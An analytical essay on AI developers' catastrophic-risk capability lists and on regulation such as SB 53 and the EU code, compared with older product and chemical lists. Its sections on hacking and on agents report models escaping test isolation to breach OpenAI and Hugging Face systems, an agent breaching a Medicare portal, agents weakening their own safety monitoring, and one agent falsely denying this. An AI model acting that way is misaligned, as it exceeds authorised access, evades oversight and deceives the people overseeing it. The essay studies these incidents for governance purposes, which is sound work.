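Anthropic listed hacking in 2024 only as something to investigate, but in April 2026 it restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. An attacker who already knows of a flaw needs only the ability to exploit it. OpenAI's Critical threshold for unknown flaws requires the ability to both find and exploit them, which Astra demonstrated a few months later.

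OpenAI's planned response went less smoothly. In 2025 it said it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In practice, it paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest run until 28 August, strengthened its safeguards along the way and released Astra on 3 September. On 28 September it was still working on a framework to codify its training practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

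No known AI-assisted cyberattack has come close to meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The restrictions on Mythos and Astra may have helped prevent one, so the lack of such an attack doesn't show that either listing was a false alarm.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when the models got past the controls that isolated them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved, and OpenAI learned of the breach only a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

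OpenAI had warned of this kind of danger in its 2025 list, writing that a model good at both hacking and working alone might bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments) and monitoring. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on that list, noted that cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against a model's own misconduct. At the High level, where OpenAI had placed Sol, those safeguards applied to large-scale internal use.

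OpenAI had identified the right danger in advance but had not protected its own tests against it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's later tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach.

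OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol has access to tools during training or testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the extra computing adds roughly 20% to the cost of the monitored work. The company also concluded that it needed a broader approach than the Preparedness Framework.

### AI research

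OpenAI tracks whether models can speed up AI research because new abilities might then arrive faster than anyone could check them, and people might lose control of the systems. Faster research harms nobody directly, and no incident database lists excessive research speed as an incident, so researchers can score only whether the capability arrived.

By November 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol fell below that level (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). A High rating means that the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

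METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

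One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold is whether AI progress runs five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. A twofold gain at another company, measured differently, suggests that the field is well beyond the 2024 pace but not close to five times it.

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it, and Anthropic relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Its announcement is therefore partly another prediction. Relying on a prediction is sensible if safeguards take months to build, but nobody can check the announcement until those models exist.

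### Biological weapons

In June 2025 OpenAI executives predicted that upcoming models would soon reach a High rating for biology, as Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-6.2 Astra has that rating, but OpenAI made both the forecast and the rating that appears to confirm it. Its ratings also lean towards caution, as OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence.

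Independent tests support the high rating more strongly than they support claims of a sudden leap. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model was highly capable across its biology tests but showed mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct step up. SecureBio also reported a weakness in one layer of an early version's safeguards, which OpenAI corrected before release. Versions with the full public safeguards refused the dangerous task throughout.

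None of these results shows that harm has occurred. A benchmark can show that a model answers questions about laboratory work, but an attacker would also need materials, equipment, skill and the wish to kill. No publicly known mass-casualty biological attack has depended on help from AI.

The absence of an attack so far is weak evidence for or against the listing. Even if models had been at the High level ever since OpenAI's forecast, 18 months without an attack would still be compatible with a true rate as high as two a year, by the rule of three for rare events. The safeguards may also have stopped someone from carrying out an attack.

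### Agents that exceed their instructions

AI agents, which use software to carry out tasks on their own, have caused real incidents of the kind that developers classify as loss of control. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026).

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that in two other cases, agents took routine instructions as permission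 to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied doing so.

OpenAI had anticipated this behaviour without giving it much weight. In the Preparedness Framework, "long-range autonomy" and "undermining safeguards" were only research categories. The governance framework added loss of control when it was published on 28 May 2026, after some of the incidents and just before the Medicare breach. Its tiers were still exploratory, except those for self-improvement. It mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, and it defines loss of control as a model evading its controls or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Breaking into a computer system isn't on that list of crimes, although evading controls may cover it.

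A capability rating can also rank models in the wrong order for this kind of harm. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. OpenAI reported that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of runs and Astra in none, although Astra is better at hacking and has the higher capability rating. OpenAI had trained Astra with particular attention to staying within its authorised scope, and good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real work.

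### Dependence on chatbots and sexual deepfakes

Other harms had no category at all. The table compares four cases with the lists in force at the time.

| Case | When | Developers' lists | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die | November 2024 | No category at Google DeepMind | Not yet published |
| Users made sexualised images of real people with Grok | Around New Year 2026 | No category at OpenAI or Google DeepMind; none among Anthropic's 2024 thresholds | General duty to look for other risks |
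| OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal | June 2026 | OpenAI tracked cyber; autonomy for research only; loss of control exploratory | Cyber offence and loss of control |
| OpenAI agents weakened monitoring | Reported October 2026 | OpenAI had "undermining safeguards" for research only; loss of control exploratory | Loss of control |

OpenAI knew that people might form unhealthy attachments to chatbots. When it dropped persuasion in April 2025, it said it was still studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effect on emotional well-being. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts its mental-health tests in a chapter on health, separate from the Preparedness assessment. A bad result on these tests can lead OpenAI to change the model, but it can't push the model over a High or Critical threshold.

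The manipulation categories don't fit well either. Google DeepMind's definition is about misuse, but a lonely person can come to depend on a chatbot without anyone misusing it. The EU code's general duty to consider public health is a better way to cover such cases, but the developer decides whether the risk is systemic.

Sexual deepfakes show a different limit of these lists. People could already make fake nude pictures in 2021, so the harm would probably fail OpenAI's "net new" test. Since then, they have become easier to make and more people have the tools. A developer who watches for new abilities can overlook an old one that has become easy to use. In this case, the response eventually came from the EU, which banned such systems under the AI Act.

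### What would count as a miss

Developers can reply that they wrote these lists only for catastrophes. OpenAI set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and says it has other safeguards for lesser harms. This is a fair reply to critics who only count incidents, but it also means that developers can't cite recorded incidents that happen to match a category as evidence that their lists predicted well.

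A fair score would separate three outcomes, all of which need severe harm to which a model made a real contribution:

- Missing category: the harm came from a capability that the developer wasn't tracking at the time. This is a miss in the ordinary sense.
- Wrong rating: the developer tracked the capability but had rated the model below the threshold that should have triggered safeguards.
- Failed safeguards: the developer had rated the model correctly and the harm happened anyway. The list was right, as it was with Credit Suisse.

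None of the agent incidents was severe enough to count. If you scored the Hugging Face breach as a smaller version of a more severe event, it would be mainly a failure of safeguards and partly a result of underestimating the model. The Medicare breach would fall between a category missing from the lists and a weak category.

The answer also depends on how severe harm is defined. OpenAI's governance framework sets the threshold at a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework sets it at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people through an untracked capability would therefore count as a severe harm the list missed under the first definition, but not under the second.

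Self-harm linked to chatbots is the hardest case for the developers. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were between about 10,000 and 110,000 such harms in 2025. If 20% of the lower figure, or 2% of the higher one, were deaths or grave injuries, the total would be about 2,000, enough to reach the scale in the Preparedness Framework. Nobody knows the real share, or how many of those people would have hurt themselves without a chatbot. The governance framework would exclude these deaths and injuries regardless of their number, because they didn't happen in a single incident.

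## Do lessons from product lists carry over to AI capabilities?

Developers wrote their capability lists to prevent disasters that have not happened, so nobody can yet directly measure how accurate those lists are. The next best evidence is the record of older lists of devices, chemicals and banks. Its percentages don't carry over to AI, because a figure such as the FDA's 7% coverage depends on how many products the regulator listed. The reasons the older lists missed harm are more likely to apply.

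### Where the comparison holds

AI developers, like regulators of new products, have to name categories before they have much experience of harm. Several of EPA's wrong predictions about mutations involved chemicals for which no related chemical had been tested. For most of the capabilities they list, AI developers also have no earlier cases to learn from, such as a previous AI-assisted epidemic.

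Lists can also push activity towards whatever they leave out. Receipt makers moved from bisphenol A to bisphenol S, and banks moved into assets with low risk weights. AI developers could make a similar switch, because they train a model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for doing tasks well. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that limiting pretraining alone could lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. A capability list is harder to evade, because it applies to what the finished model can do. But developers who test only for listed capabilities have little reason to look for other dangers.

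The closest parallel is chemicals that become dangerous in combination, like the two at Whitehall Leather. The Hugging Face breach also required a combination of models that were good at hacking and could work alone, reduced safeguards, and a way out of the test environment. A rating for hacking ability covers only one of these factors.

AI developers could test every pair of capability categories, because six categories make only 15 pairs, while testing every pair is impossible with thousands of chemicals. But a model's danger also depends on the tools, passwords and software that users give it, and no developer can test all of those.

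### Where the comparison is weaker

Few companies build the most capable AI models. METR counted twelve that had published safety policies by December 2025, whereas EPA inherited about 62,000 chemicals. Chemical regulators need a list because they can't examine every chemical, but an AI regulator could examine each leading model individually.

This advantage lasts only as long as dangerous models are hard to build. In the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), California's legislators warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

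Developers can also test a model more thoroughly before release than a manufacturer can test a hip implant, which may take years to wear out inside a patient. Developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once and repeat any test that gives an odd result. But the Hugging Face breach happened during testing, so some of the danger comes before release. The capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

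Another difference is that AI developers list capabilities rather than uses. This avoids the FDA's mistake with vaginal mesh, because a dangerous capability stays on the list whatever people use the model for. But EPA and OSHA also list chemicals by their properties, and each list still missed at least half of the reactive chemical accidents CSB studied.

Developers can argue that their lists are only for rare, extreme harm, so low coverage of scams and fake pictures doesn't matter. The device record partly supports this, since the FDA's high-risk class predicted the most serious recalls much better than it predicted recalls in general. But older lists missed extreme events too. The ammonium nitrate that killed 15 people at West Fertilizer was on neither agency's list. So even if poor coverage of everyday harm is acceptable, that is no reason to expect the lists to cover catastrophes well.

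### Catastrophes and late correction

Regulators corrected their lists of devices and chemicals after people had been hurt, often years after the first warning. This is the hardest part to carry over to AI, because the first catastrophe could kill so many people that correcting the list afterwards would help little. Some decisions also become hard to reverse before any harm occurs. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall every copy the way a manufacturer can recall a hip implant.

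This is a strong reason to list dangers early, but waiting can be better when the harm is limited and safeguards can be added later. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new category is dangerous, and that effective safeguards would cost 1 unit. If the regulator can impose the safeguards after the first 2 units of harm, the average loss from waiting is 0.3 units (10% of 3, the sum of the harm and the safeguards). Listing the category now costs 1 unit, so it is better to wait.

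Now suppose the first harm is irreversible and causes a loss of 1,000 units. Waiting then leads to an average loss of 100 units, so listing the category is worthwhile even if the safeguards would prevent only 2% of the harm. The same arithmetic could justify listing almost any imaginable disaster, so a regulator still needs some minimum evidence, such as a plausible account of how the harm would happen.

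Irreversible harm is also a reason not to rely on the list. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without safeguards is 10%, and listed dangers account for 80% of that chance. If safeguards stop nine in ten of the listed catastrophes, a 2.8% chance remains, with 2 points of it from unlisted dangers. Perfect safeguards for everything on the list would still leave that 2%.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too soon, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The report suggests collecting more evidence in the meantime.

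Some dangers probably produce more evidence than others before serious harm occurs. Hacking and loss of control have already produced small incidents, and OpenAI changed its monitoring after one of them. The first AI-assisted biological attack, however, might be a large one. The case for listing a capability before any incident is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for hacking.

### Ways to catch unlisted dangers

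Regulators have several ways to deal with dangers that a list leaves out. These methods differ mainly in how early they take effect and who has to make the judgement.

| Measure | When it can catch an unlisted danger | Who makes the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Residual clause | Once officials recognise the danger | Regulator, sometimes a court |
| Open-ended risk identification | Before release | Developer |
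| Hazard evaluation | Before release, sometimes during training | Developer or outside tester |
| Simple backstop | Before anyone recognises the danger | Nobody, once lawmakers have set the number |
| Scheduled revision | At the next review | Agency or legislature |
| Incident reporting | After a first incident or near miss | Developer reports, regulator interprets |

Like OSHA's and EPA's rules, the EU's AI Act has a residual clause for models that its main rule misses. Under Article 51, the European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk if it was trained with too little computing power to trigger the automatic rule but has capabilities equivalent to those of models that do. A draft US bill from Anthropic would let the government block models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants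 AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). That test depends on the size of the harm, whichever capability causes it.

The weakness of a general clause is that officials must first recognise the danger and then defend their judgement. By 2002, EPA had used its own general clause only once against a reactive hazard. An AI regulator would probably find such a clause most useful after a test or near miss had revealed a specific danger.

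Developers are the first to see a model, and they look for risks beyond the four that the EU code names. They list possible risks based on what they know about the model and about incidents and near misses with similar models, then decide which ones to assess further.

Those people also have a reason not to find anything, because each new risk means more work and perhaps a later release. It would be hard to prove that a developer should have foreseen a danger nobody else had thought of. The risk sections in Hugging Face's model cards are mostly empty, which is also discouraging. The developers covered by the code should do better because they have larger safety teams and answer to a regulator, but outsiders would need to see their reasoning to check.

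**Hazard evaluation.** CSB proposed evaluating whole chemical processes. The nearest AI equivalent is to test what people can do with a complete system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a "threat simulation" in which novices attempt simulated versions of the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps.

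Trials that compare novices with and without the model need many participants. If 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 6 of 20 with it, the success rate has tripled, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly a quarter of the time. The bigger problem is that developers name the dangerous capabilities first and then design tests for them, so the evaluations have the same gaps as the list. CSB, by contrast, wanted companies to look for any dangerous reaction.

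California may require more independent testing. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the California governor's office recommended outside tests throughout training, development and deployment. Testers who choose their own questions could find dangers that the developer hadn't listed, although they would still miss any that neither they nor the developer thought of.

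SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review developments every year, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The department has asked for public comments on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies and models the law covers.

A deadline forces officials to review the scope even if no scandal has occurred, but a yearly review may be too slow. OpenAI's top rating for hacking rose from High to Critical in less than seven months of 2026. The department also can only advise the legislature on changes to the scope, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, so a correction requires a review and then a new law.

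Incident reports can reveal a danger that nobody predicted, and reports of near misses can do so before anyone is hurt. California, New York and Illinois have incident-reporting rules for advanced AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, while California and the EU code vary theirs by severity.

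A short deadline doesn't help if the law defines an incident too narrowly. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover OpenAI's hacking incident. The law does name cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among its catastrophic risks, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers named the right kind of event but set the damage threshold too high for them to learn from smaller incidents.

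EU law did better in this case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In August OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), and the governor's office has since recommended wider reporting. A broader definition would bring in many trivial reports, so the state would need staff who can pick out the important ones. Broadening it still seems worthwhile, because near misses may be the only chance to correct a list before a catastrophe.

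### Compute thresholds as a backstop

The leverage ratio protects against badly chosen risk weights because it ignores them. Lawmakers have tried something similar for AI by counting the computing operations a developer uses to train a model. Anyone with the developer's records can check the number, and nobody has to guess which capability will be dangerous.

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>, and Orrick notes that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above that threshold must publish a report on each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

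California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold that now looks too high. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had reduced the computing needed. A developer is still subject to the law if it trains even one model above the threshold.

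California's threshold may still have covered the most capable models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If they did, the threshold covered them but missed capable models just below it.

The EU's lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations covers more of these models, but better algorithms will also allow capable models to fall below it. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 needed about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that newer methods could cut this to a third. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a developer could build an equally capable model below the EU threshold in a little over three years. The user backslashN worries that this would also undermine international agreements that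 depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because a secret project could use a smaller cluster.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in Anthropic's draft bill is too low. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times the threshold. Kaplan's disclosure weakens that comparison, since some models that advanced the frontier used less than a tenth as many operations.

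Sacks could still be right that a fixed compute threshold will become less accurate over time. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary companies will cross the threshold with harmless models, which lowers precision. Better algorithms will also leave more of the dangerous models below it, which lowers coverage. Raising or lowering the threshold would improve one of these measures but worsen the other.

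Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. This measure reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms but misses what reinforcement learning adds. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, while their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit based on loss alone would therefore have rated GPT-4.5 as more dangerous than o3, although these comparisons are rough because the test settings varied.

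Compute thresholds also differ from the leverage ratio in a more basic way, because they only determine which developers must take other precautions. A model below the threshold may have no such precautions, whereas the minimum capital that a leverage ratio requires protects depositors even when regulators have misjudged the risk of every asset.

A closer equivalent would be a minimum set of protections for every model. The Governor of California's office has recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and a verified way for them to shut down their models. These protections would still apply if a model turned out to be more dangerous than expected from the amount of computing used to train it. The objection is that most of the companies would be paying for protections on models that could never cause a catastrophe.

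### The case for fixed lists

Defenders of fixed lists value legal certainty. A developer planning an expensive training run needs to know which rules will apply. It can count the computing operations in the run, but it can't know whether an official will later decide that its model meets a general test of danger. A fixed list also makes it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike by stretching a vague rule. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for its clear scope and its focus on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones.

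The second argument is that open-ended duties cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. These duties require lawyers, safety researchers and outside testers, and much of that expense doesn't depend on the company's size. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million but 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion. Rules meant to restrain the largest developers could therefore protect them from smaller competitors.

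A fixed list is also easier to enforce. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. A prosecutor can prove that a developer passed the law's threshold and published nothing, but it would be much harder to prove that a developer hadn't thought carefully enough about unknown risks. EPA's rare use of its general clause supports this point.

These are good arguments for keeping a list, but they don't show that a list is enough. Being certain which side of a line a model is on is less useful if the model's danger no longer depends much on which side that is. The Reason Foundation itself says the definition of a frontier model could be better.

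Much of the conflict comes from expecting one rule to serve every purpose. Fines need a clear standard that a court can apply. A duty to report near misses, or to give outside testers access, can be broader because a company can comply without predicting harm. The cost to small developers would also be modest if they only had to report incidents.

Emergency powers are harder to reconcile with legal certainty. The governor's office wants the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown. This power would be most valuable against a danger that nobody had listed, so no company could know in advance exactly when the state might use it. Lawmakers could restrict the power with a short time limit and quick court review, but they can't remove the uncertainty without also giving up the ability to respond to a danger nobody foresaw.
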